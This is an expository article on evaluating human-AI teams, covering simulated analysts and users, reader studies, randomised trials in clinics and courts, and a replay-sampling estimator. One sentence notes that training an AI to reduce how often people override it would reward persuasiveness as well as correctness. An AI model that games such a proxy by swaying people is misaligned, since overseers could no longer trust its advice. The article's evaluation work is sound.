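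They point to LMArena, a public website that ranks language models using votes from large numbers of people, as a sign that this can work. But the voters mostly say which of two answers they prefer, so LMArena shows that opinions are easy to collect, and a hospital needs more than opinions. Nurses' time costs more than volunteers' time, and finding out whether a patient deteriorated takes longer than casting a vote. The reply about clinical trials is stronger because medicine already pays for careful evidence when lives are at stake.

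Another objection is that a public leaderboard would have to rely on indirect measures, or proxies, for qualities such as trust and mental effort. Established ways of measuring these need surveys, trained observers or people who think aloud, which is impractical with hundreds of anonymous entries. Testers would have to infer them from logs of what people clicked and typed, after first showing that a pattern in the logs really measures, say, appropriate reliance.

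Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but don't think it should delay their proposal. They argue that good benchmarks of team performance would give developers a reason to improve teamwork even without perfect proxies. This works if the benchmark scores the team's results, but much less well if it scores a proxy. For example, training an AI to reduce how often people override it would reward it for being persuasive as well as for being right.

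People also vary in skill and motivation, which makes results harder to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues think standard experimental methods can handle most of this variation, but they say researchers first need to measure people's skill at working with AI. Otherwise, a model could rank higher because its testers happened to be better at using it.

One proposed first benchmark uses real software problems from public code repositories. It would compare developers working alone, an AI working alone, developers working with an AI in real time, and developers using the results of an AI that works separately. Researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved, how good the code was and how long it took. They would also check whether developers were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions, and test the developers without AI before and after to see whether their skills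 had changed.

Because this design includes both baselines, it could detect synergy, and the tests without AI could reveal a loss of skill that would not show in team scores. Software suits a first attempt because the results are fairly easy to check and bugs in a test do no harm. But the AI may be confidently wrong on few ordinary software problems. A version for hospitals or control rooms would have to add such cases deliberately, as Morey and colleagues did, and report their results separately from the average.

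## Testing teaming algorithms with simulated people

Comparing several teaming algorithms makes tests with real participants even more expensive. Suppose a bank wants to compare ways of dividing 10,000 fraud alerts among 50 analysts. An algorithm might send any alert to any analyst, so the bank needs to know what all 50 would decide about each alert, a total of 500,000 decisions. At five minutes each, they would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

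The bank's records can't fill the gap. They usually contain only one analyst's decision on each alert, and no analyst decisions on payments that software handled alone. They also show only what analysts did under the old arrangement, when they could see the old software's score.

Public data are scarce too. When Alves and colleagues released the FiFAR fraud dataset in 2023, they knew of only two public sets of real decisions suitable for training an algorithm to choose among several people. One had 4,374 chest X-rays, and the other had 1,471 tweets, of which each of 170 workers had labelled about 87. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) recruited 227 radiologists for *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, but their collection covers only 324 cases.

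Researchers train or test teaming algorithms with simulated humans, which are programs that stand in for people. Some consist of a single error rate, while others are language models instructed to behave like a customer. Kulveit and colleagues place simulated humans in the middle of their three tiers of evaluation.

### Error rates set by hand

The simplest simulated human needs only the correct answers and a chosen accuracy. The program answers correctly at that rate and wrongly the rest of the time. Researchers usually vary the accuracy by category. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was always right about some kinds of everyday image and guessed on the others. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) uses one expert who is always right on the first 30% of categories and another who is always right on the next 30%. The experts in *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) specialise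 in different groups of dog breeds. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* uses three simulated experts, one of whom always guesses, and some of its tests also change which experts are available and how skilled they are.

Researchers know which simulated expert should get each case, so they can check whether an algorithm chooses correctly. They can also create conditions that would be hard to arrange with people. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports a test that kept adding experts with redundant skills. Under one existing method, the AI's own accuracy fell from 83.1% with 8 experts to 68.0% with 32. This drop reveals a fault in the method that would matter whatever real experts are like.

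Hand-set error rates are much less useful for predicting a team's performance, because they ignore how hard each case is. Suppose an AI defers 100 cases and would have got 50 of them right. A simulated reviewer set to 80% accuracy on every case gets 80 right, a gain of 30. If the cases are also hard for people and real reviewers get only 60 right, the real gain is 10, a third of what the simulation predicted.

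### FiFAR's 50 analysts

Alves and colleagues wanted simulated analysts whose errors depend on the case. They started with a million artificial applications for bank accounts, which researchers had generated from anonymised real ones, each with a label of fraudulent or legitimate. For each analyst, two formulas give the probability of an error:

P(rejecting a legitimate application) = σ(β₀ − α*s*)

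P(accepting a fraudulent application) = σ(β₁ + α*s*)

- *s* is how innocent the application looks to this analyst. It is a weighted sum of the application's details and the AI's risk score, scaled so that only the relative sizes of the weights matter.
- β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's basic rates of the two errors.
- α sets how strongly the errors depend on the case.
- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability.

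The table works this out for a made-up analyst with β₀ = −2.2, β₁ = −0.4 and α = 1.

| How the application looks | Chance of rejecting it if legitimate | Chance of accepting it if fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious (*s* = −1) | 23% | 20% |
| Neutral (*s* = 0) | 10% | 40% |
| Innocent (*s* = 1) | 4% | 65% |

The program then flips the correct label with the calculated probability. Because the flip is random, a simulated analyst can judge two identical applications differently, as real people do.

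The weights determine an analyst's habits. A negative weight on age, for example, makes older applicants look more suspicious. Alves and colleagues created four groups with similar overall error rates, and made some of the analysts worse than the AI:

- Standard analysts use the AI's score and an average of twelve details, and are on average as unfair to older applicants as the AI is.
- Unfair analysts are more likely to reject legitimate older applicants.
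- Model-agreeing analysts lean heavily on the AI's score.
- Sparse analysts use fewer details.

A table sets how many applications each analyst can review in each batch. If a batch has 250 applications and people can review 20% of them, each of the 50 analysts gets one. In a batch of 5,000, each gets 20, which gives an algorithm more options for matching applications to analysts. The researchers also varied the limits between analysts and, in some tests, made half of them absent. Combining these settings gave 300 scenarios. The training data contain one analyst's decision per application, as a bank's records would, but the test data contain every analyst's decision on each application, so a tester can look up the result of any assignment.

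The next table gives the cost of errors for three ways of assigning the applications selected for review. It covers batches of 5,000 applications, of which people could review half. A missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongly rejected customer about 0.05. If the AI decided every application alone, its errors would cost 918.

| Analysts available | Random assignment | Each application to the analyst with the lowest predicted cost | Best predicted assignment for the whole batch |
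|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Model-agreeing | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Unfair | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Planning the whole batch was the best method for every group except the standard analysts, for whom it was the worst. A bank's choice of algorithm therefore depends on which group its real analysts resemble, but the bank can't learn that from FiFAR, because Alves and colleagues did not fit the simulated analysts to real ones.

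The unfair analysts had the lowest costs, so comparing algorithms on cost alone is risky. With random assignment, the team wrongly rejected legitimate applicants from one age group about five times as often as those from the other, compared with about three times as often for the AI alone.

FiFAR is useful for testing whether an algorithm stays within staff limits, handles absences and learns from incomplete records. It can't show how much money a bank would save. Its simulated analysts don't tire, learn from mistakes or behave differently when an algorithm sends them harder cases. Each detail of an application also shifts an analyst's error rate in only one direction, which Alves and colleagues warn may exaggerate biases. They say a bank would need decisions by real experts to train a system for actual use.

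The first comparison on FiFAR included no established method of learning to defer, because the researchers found none that could work within each analyst's limits. For the DeCCaF tests in 2024, they adapted earlier deferral methods to do so. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) also simulates people, but the AI advises them instead of deferring cases to them. These simulated users have different levels of expertise and accept or override the AI's recommendations in healthcare, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices. Each record includes the AI's confidence, the user's reason for any override and the outcome, so researchers can study when overriding helps.

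### Models fitted to recorded decisions

Researchers can also train a simulated human on real records. DeCCaF includes a model of this kind, which estimates each analyst's chance of being right, though so far Alves and colleagues have trained it only on simulated analysts. Its inputs are the details of a case, the analyst's identity and, optionally, any AI score the analyst saw. The researchers fitted one model to the whole team because a single analyst may have too few records to train on.

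The records limit how accurate such a model can be. If a bank has always sent large business payments to Ana, the records don't show how Ben would handle them, so the model has to predict this from his other work. The prediction could be badly wrong, and no one could tell from the old records.

Fitting the simulated expert in the same way as the AI creates another difficulty. In 2018 Madras and colleagues used the same type of program for both, but gave the expert additional information. Alves and colleagues avoided this method for FiFAR because the two programs might agree too often, which would make a team look less useful than it is. Setting the expert's errors by hand without accounting for difficulty tends to make the team look more useful than it is.

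### Partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

A simulated analyst makes one decision and moves on to the next case. When a person and an AI act together over time, the simulated person also has to respond to what the AI does. The easiest simulated partner to create is another copy of the AI, but research from 2019 to 2021 on two cooperative games showed that this can work very badly.

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and build sequences of cards by giving each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. An AI that practises only with itself can develop a code that no other player knows, in which a hint about blue cards might mean "discard your oldest card".

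In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues compared a leading AI of this kind with one trained using Other-Play. This method shuffles the colours between the two players during practice so that codes based on particular colours stop working. The table gives approximate average scores.

| Training | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24 | 2.5 | 9 |
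| Other-Play, with an added training task | 24 | 22 | 16 |

Testing each AI with itself would have shown no difference between them. Pairing separately trained copies revealed the private codes without any human players and correctly predicted which AI would do better with people. But it predicted the scores themselves poorly, underestimating one AI's and overestimating the other's.

A team's score also doesn't always reflect how much people like the AI. In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had 29 people play Hanabi with an Other-Play AI and with a simpler one that followed hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. Kulveit and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of creative breakthroughs between people and AI, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

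In the video game Overcooked, cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a cramped, shared kitchen. If two copies of an AI always walk clockwise around the counter, they never collide, but a person who walks the other way will block them. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing a simplified version in pairs and trained a program to imitate them. They trained an AI to cook with this imitation, then tested it with a second imitation built from separate recordings before trying it with people. AI trained this way did much better with people than AI that had practised only with itself.

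In 2021 DeepMind researchers trained an Overcooked AI without human data, using a varied set of artificial partners that included unskilled early versions of each one. It did better with people than an AI trained with an imitation of human players. A set of simulated people should therefore include a wide range of behaviour, because a single average player may leave an AI unprepared for people who play differently.

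### Language models playing a user

Language models can simulate people who talk. A researcher gives the model a role, such as a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes, and the conversation so far. The model writes the customer's next message and may rate the service at the end. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole teams, whose members move around a map and talk to each other. The paper compares a simulated rescue mission with one that real teams carried out.

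The most direct evidence comes from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, normally played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers, using the same agent throughout. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but scored higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

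The simulated customers made the agent's job easier because they gave more information at the start and seldom got angry when the agent made a mistake. The table compares people with one of the models, GPT-4o.

| Share of customer messages that were | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

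Making the simulation more realistic was difficult. On 50 tasks, the researchers told a model about the differences they had found and asked it to behave more like a person. Some habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, and its success rates moved further from the human ones. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave more like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

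The size of the error also varies with the task and the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with four models as the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then gave people 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. Simulated customers had succeeded on an average of 50% of attempts at these tasks, and American participants succeeded on 45.2%, which looks fairly close.

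The match was much worse at particular levels of simulated success. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had failed all five times, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded three times out of five. Luck may explain part of the first gap, since a task with a true success rate of 30% will produce five failures in a row about 17% of the time, but it doesn't easily explain the second. Because the errors go in both directions, a tester can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount.

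Simulated customers also predicted the agent's success with real people less accurately for some groups. Averaged across the levels of difficulty, the simulated and real success rates differed by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%), which a test that used only simulated customers would have missed.

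Kulveit and colleagues object that people simulated by language models probably under-represent real people's cognitive biases, fatigue, emotions and variety. The two τ-bench studies support them on emotions and variety. Neither study measured fatigue or automation bias, which matter more for a nurse on a night shift than for a retail customer. Researchers can specify fatigue themselves, as Mou and colleagues did for their simulated radiologist, but then they need to know how quickly real radiologists tire.

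Newer models still make some of these mistakes. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user who wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. When a simulated user made the same request, one agent delivered the images and another delivered only instructions for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In other sessions, simulated users found and fixed bugs in the agent's code, while the real users had only reported that something didn't work.

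### How to check a simulator

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists studies that evaluated simulated people by comparing the average prices people and language models would pay, correlating their ratings, or asking readers to tell human and AI writing apart. A simulator could pass these tests and still lead a hospital to choose the wrong teaming algorithm.

A more useful test is whether the simulator can predict real decisions that its developers held back. Its score should be compared with a simple baseline, because if analysts approve 90% of alerts, a program that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time but can't help decide which analyst should get which alert. The simulator's probabilities should also be well calibrated. If the simulator has to represent new staff, developers should hold back all the decisions of some people, because holding back only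 some of each person's decisions would test it on people whose other decisions were used to build it.

A simulator that accurately predicts past decisions may become less accurate when a new algorithm changes what people see. Developers can therefore check whether the simulator ranks several algorithms in the same order as a trial with people does. Kendall's τ measures this agreement as the share of algorithm pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

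Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used this to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people made things such as apps, games and designs with AI agents. Each simulator ranked nine agents, which makes 36 pairs. The best, SimulatorArena, had a τ of 0.67, which corresponds to 30 pairs in the same order as with real users and 6 in the opposite order. The table gives each simulator's score out of 100 for ranking the agents, for matching users' behaviour as a group, and for staying faithful to the particular user it represented. Three simulators used the researchers' own method, which gives a language model a profile of the user. Another came from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

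| Simulator | Ranking agents | Matching users as a group | Matching the individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| User profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| User profile with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| User profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The most realistic simulator was not the best at ranking agents. Sonnet 5 matched users more closely than SimulatorArena did, but its τ was only 0.44, which means it put about 26 pairs of agents in the right order and 10 in the wrong order. With only nine agents, a difference of four pairs could be partly luck. The same language model also rated the satisfaction of both real and simulated users, so any bias in its ratings could make the rankings from the two groups look more alike than they are.

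Researchers can also check their tests by deliberately damaging a simulator and seeing whether the tests detect the damage. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues made ten such changes, for example by telling simulated users to favour one agent, approve broken work, pursue a different goal or stop early. They counted a change as detected if at least one measure in a set of tests fell reliably. Of three existing sets of tests, two detected six changes and one detected five. A fourth, which used the behavioural part of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' scale, detected none, though it was built for customer service. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the changes and the tests, so other people's changes would be a harder test.

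Detecting a fault across many sessions is also much easier than detecting it in one. On the researchers' own measures, the normal version of a session scored higher than the damaged version in only 53% to 75% of pairs, depending on the change made. A cut-off strict enough to reject 95% of a mixed group of damaged sessions also rejected 90% of the normal simulated ones.

Some faults made the simulation look more realistic. Simulated users without faults sent more messages than real users, so stopping them early brought their session lengths closer to those of real users. The measures of group behaviour therefore failed to detect this fault, although users who leave early have less chance to find mistakes.

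A bank could use the same method on simulated analysts by making some of them follow the AI's wrong advice more often. If the results barely change, the bank's test can't detect over-reliance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every field the system will cover. Developers should report whether the ranking stays the same with people. For high-stakes work, the smaller set should also include cases where the AI is confidently wrong, because an overly agreeable simulated user is most likely to hide a failure in those cases.

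## Trials with real people

Once simulation has cut a long list of teaming algorithms to a few, real people have to try them in a simulator, on recorded cases or in live work. Trials closer to live work give more relevant results, but researchers have less control over them and find it harder to know what would have happened without the AI.

Many studies don't test systems in live work. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports. Thirteen described systems that met all three of the review's criteria for an agent, which included taking several steps towards a goal. Only two of the 13 tested nurses and AI together in live care.

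### Simulator studies and reader studies

In a simulator study, people handle made-up cases in an artificial setting, such as a mock cockpit. Researchers know the right answers and can make the AI fail when they choose without hurting anyone, so they can show how a design change affects what people do when the AI is wrong. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, pharmacists checked medications with either an AI that gave only advice or one that also showed how uncertain it was. Bad advice from the first AI lowered the pharmacists' accuracy, while the second protected them against approving the wrong medication. The analysis covers about 5,200 checks, but only 15 people used each version, so a few unusual pharmacists could have affected the result.

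Failures are usually far more common in a simulator than at work, because researchers can't wait months for one to happen. A simulator study can therefore greatly overstate how many real failures people would catch, since people who see an error every few minutes keep looking for errors. In Wolfe's search experiments, people missed rare targets far more often than common ones. Participants may also be more careful than usual because they know someone is watching, though knowing that no patient will suffer may reduce their care.

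In a reader study, named after the radiologists who "read" scans, the same experts judge the same recorded cases with and without AI. Each expert is compared with their own unaided work, so differences in skill between experts largely cancel out. Researchers can also run the AI alone on the same cases, which gives them all three scores needed to test for synergy. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one such study, in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, from 83% to 86%. It also raised their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, from 77% to 79%.

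Memory can bias the comparison, since a radiologist may recognise a striking scan the second time. Researchers therefore leave several weeks between the two readings and have half the radiologists start with the AI. This doesn't remove the bias completely, because a radiologist who saw the AI point out a tumour in the first session may remember where it was in the second, which would make the "unaided" score too high.

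Reader studies can also make people look worse than they are. In 2008, David Gur and colleagues found that radiologists interpreted the same mammograms more accurately in the clinic than in a laboratory study. *ESR Essentials* reports a similar pattern in research on AI. In reader studies of standard mammograms, AI alone had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. But when researchers compared AI with the original readings from ordinary screening, the two did about equally well. The second comparison is also biased, because radiologists' suspicions largely determined which women had biopsies, so the records may omit tumours that only the AI would have flagged.

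### Silent trials and live trials

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases but nobody sees its output. This exposes patients to no new risk and shows whether the software handles late, missing or badly formatted data. It can't show how people would respond to the AI.

Even the AI's own accuracy can be hard to measure when people make the decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, repayment records later showed who was right. If the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A similar problem occurs in hospitals. If software predicts that a patient will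 collapse, without alerting staff, and a nurse independently prevents it, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD avoided part of this problem. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists examined each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, but a high AI score could still send the case to a joint discussion. This kept the radiologists' first readings independent of the AI and let the researchers learn what happened to women whom only the AI had flagged.

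A live randomised trial assigns people at random to work with or without the AI on real cases, so it can show whether introducing the AI changed the outcome, whatever the reason. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one that randomised 15,965 hospital patients under 39 doctors. For half of the patients, the doctor received an AI report on the patient's heart trace, with a warning if the risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

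Randomising individual patients makes the two groups very similar, but each doctor then treats patients from both. A doctor who learns from the AI's warnings may apply the lesson to patients in both groups, so the trial underestimates the benefit. Researchers can avoid this by randomising doctors or, as in the CONCERN trial, whole hospital units. They then need more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Researchers usually multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 90 patients per doctor, a correlation of 0.0056 requires a sample 1.5 times as large.

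### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) used that multiplier to plan a trial in a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see the patients there. The software used the language model GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the consultation. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, along with advice that the officer could ignore.

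In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors had reviewed 1,469 records from the tool's earlier use in these clinics. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 consultations, and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 consultations, the officer's first notes contained a risk that was fully removed in the final version. These counts could not show whether patients were better off overall, which was a good reason to run a trial.

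Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. The staff who telephoned patients and the doctors who judged the outcomes did not know which officers had used the AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
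| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Chance could explain the adjusted difference, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused.

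The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but not a much smaller benefit. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Mixing between the groups may also have hidden part of the benefit, because officers in the same clinic could discuss cases and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the AI.

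The AI had clearer effects on the officers' work. Doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they found an appropriate diagnosis in the notes were 74% higher with the AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so better notes are only indirect evidence of better care. The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. This suggests that the officers' under-reliance on the AI limited its benefit, a problem that measuring only the AI's accuracy would have missed.

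### Time to learn

Officers in the Kenyan trial had almost three months to get used to the AI, much longer than participants in most experiments have. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors completed a median of five cases, which is too few to learn when to trust the model. Even after 20 cases with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, about 36% of people will not have seen an error.

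People also need to find out when the AI was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), by a team led by Julian Berger and Stefan Herzog, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release about the work, participants learned the right answer after each decision in only 10 of the 74 papers. Teams tended to achieve synergy when people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI. Explanations alone were associated with clearly negative synergy, and feedback alone made no clear difference.

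A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, and at most ten could have included the successful combination. Those studies may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The result justifies running an experiment on feedback, but it does not yet show that feedback produces synergy.

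Trials should give people about as much feedback as they would get at work. A fraud analyst may learn within weeks that an approved payment was fraudulent, while a radiologist may wait two years to learn of a missed tumour, or never find out. Telling radiologists the answer immediately in a trial would make the team look better than it would be in a clinic. Researchers can compare people's performance at the start and end of a trial to see how much they have learned.

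### Which baseline to beat

A trial that compares staff with and without AI tests only for augmentation. That is enough when the law forbids using the AI alone or the AI can't do the whole job. The Kenyan software could not examine a child or give an injection, so the clinics only needed to know whether it helped their officers enough to justify its cost.

If the AI could legally and practically do the job alone, the team has to perform better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Otherwise the organisation may be paying for people who make the results worse. In the trial with 50 doctors, the language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. But someone had already examined the patients and written up the findings, so the result doesn't show that the model could replace doctors.

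The human baseline should be current practice, which may involve more than one person. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or an AI-supported one. In the AI-supported procedure, the AI marked suspicious areas and selected the riskiest mammograms for two radiologists to read, leaving the rest to one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports that, for every 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, 1.55 had cancers that screening missed but that were found before the next round, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI procedure passed. It also cut radiologists'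 reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

MASAI had no AI-alone group, so it can't show synergy. But it did answer the hospitals' question of whether they could safely use less of their radiologists' time.

The AI baseline should be the version that the organisation would use. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, though it did no better on the cancers that screening had missed. Researchers can update the AI-alone score by running a new version on stored images, but the team's score may also change, and measuring that requires a new test with radiologists.

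### Comparing all three in a courtroom

Nobody can both jail and release the same person to see which decision was right. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues developed a way to compare the human, the AI and the team on such decisions. They applied it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signed promise to return or demands cash bail.

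The Public Safety Assessment is a simple algorithm that uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. A trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases randomized whether the judge saw this information.

The judge can wrongly release someone who goes on to offend, or demand bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Court records show the first mistake but not the second, because nobody sees what people given bail demands would have done without them. Randomising which cases come with the recommendation provides a way around this. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases without the recommendation and 1,000 with it.

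| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 560 | 530 |
| Released and offended | 140 | 120 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 350 |

Because the two groups were formed at random, they should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The second group has 30 fewer of these people among those released, so it must have 30 more among those who faced bail. The recommendation therefore prevented 20 wrongful releases and caused 30 unnecessary bail demands, for a net increase of 10 errors. Researchers can calculate this change without knowing how many errors the judge makes in total. If a wrongful release counts as 1 and an unnecessary bail demand counts as ℓ, the recommendation changes the weighted error total by 30ℓ − 20, so it helps only if ℓ is below two-thirds.

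The method assumes that arrested people don't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might affect how they behave. It also assumes that seeing the recommendation in one case doesn't change the judge's later decisions. This second assumption is hard to defend if judges learn from the algorithm, because they can use what they learn in every case.

Researchers can also estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, although it decided no cases. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the algorithm would have demanded bail from 200 people whom the judge released. If 150 of them behaved well and 50 offended, following the algorithm would have added 150 errors and avoided 50. Suppose it would also have released 90 people from whom the judge demanded bail. Nobody knows how they would have behaved, so releasing them might have avoided or added up to 90 errors. The algorithm alone would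 therefore have made between 10 and 190 more errors than the judge, so the judge did better however those 90 people would have behaved. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining the cases decided with the recommendation and those decided without it, which D’Amour calls the best anyone can do without further assumptions.

In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the recommendation was not shown and in 24.5% when it was available. Seeing it did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three risks. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary bail much more often than the judge did, as would Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person. Showing the recommendation only in the highest-risk cases would have lowered the error rate for new crimes by about one percentage point.

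These results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, so the researchers present them as an illustration. The analysis also judges the same recommendation separately against each of three risks. The algorithm recommended bail in more than a third of cases, but only 5% of the people arrested went on to commit a new violent offence. When only violence counts, most bail recommendations are errors, even if the algorithm made them because the person was likely to miss a court date.

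### TEAM-DESIGN

An organisation that already uses a human-AI team can replay some tasks with only the human or only the AI. A radiologist can read a scan again and a programmer can redo a task, though nobody can rerun an arrest. Replaying tasks takes staff time or computing, so *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents TEAM-DESIGN, a method for choosing which ones to replay.

The aim is to estimate two gains. If T is the team's result on a task, Y_H the human's result alone and Y_A the AI's, then

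Δ_H = average of (T − Y_H) and Δ_A = average of (T − Y_A)

The organisation should keep the team only if both gains exceed a minimum that it sets in advance, which can be zero.

It starts with a pilot that runs all three arrangements on a small, separate set of tasks. The pilot gives a rough estimate of each gain. It also provides data for a model that predicts how the human or the AI would have done alone, using information such as running time or failed tests.

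Each later task then gets two replay probabilities, one for the human and one for the AI. The formula for each is

*q* = √( λ*s* / (η*d*²*c*) )

- *s* is the expected squared error of the prediction for this kind of task.
- *d* is the distance between the pilot's estimate of the gain and the required minimum, with a small adjustment that keeps it above zero.
- *c* is the cost of the replay.
- λ sets how much weight this comparison gets relative to the other.
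- η keeps the total within the budget.

All else being equal, a task whose result is four times as hard to predict is twice as likely to get a replay, and one that costs four times as much is half as likely. The team has to pass both comparisons, and extra evidence about an already clear gain doesn't help, so more of the budget goes to the comparison that is harder to settle. The method also gives every kind of task a minimum probability of a replay, set above zero. Random draws then decide whether a task gets both replays, one or neither.

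For each task, the estimated gain over the human is

T − *m* − (*R*/*q*)(Y_H − *m*)

Here *m* is the model's prediction of the human's result, and *R* is 1 if the human replayed the task and 0 otherwise. Suppose the team succeeded (T = 1), the model predicts a 70% chance that the human would succeed (*m* = 0.7), and *q* is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimate is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the human replays the task and fails, it is 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8. Either number is a poor estimate for a single task, but over tasks that the human would fail, the average is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 1, the true gain. A bad prediction makes the estimates noisier but does not bias them.

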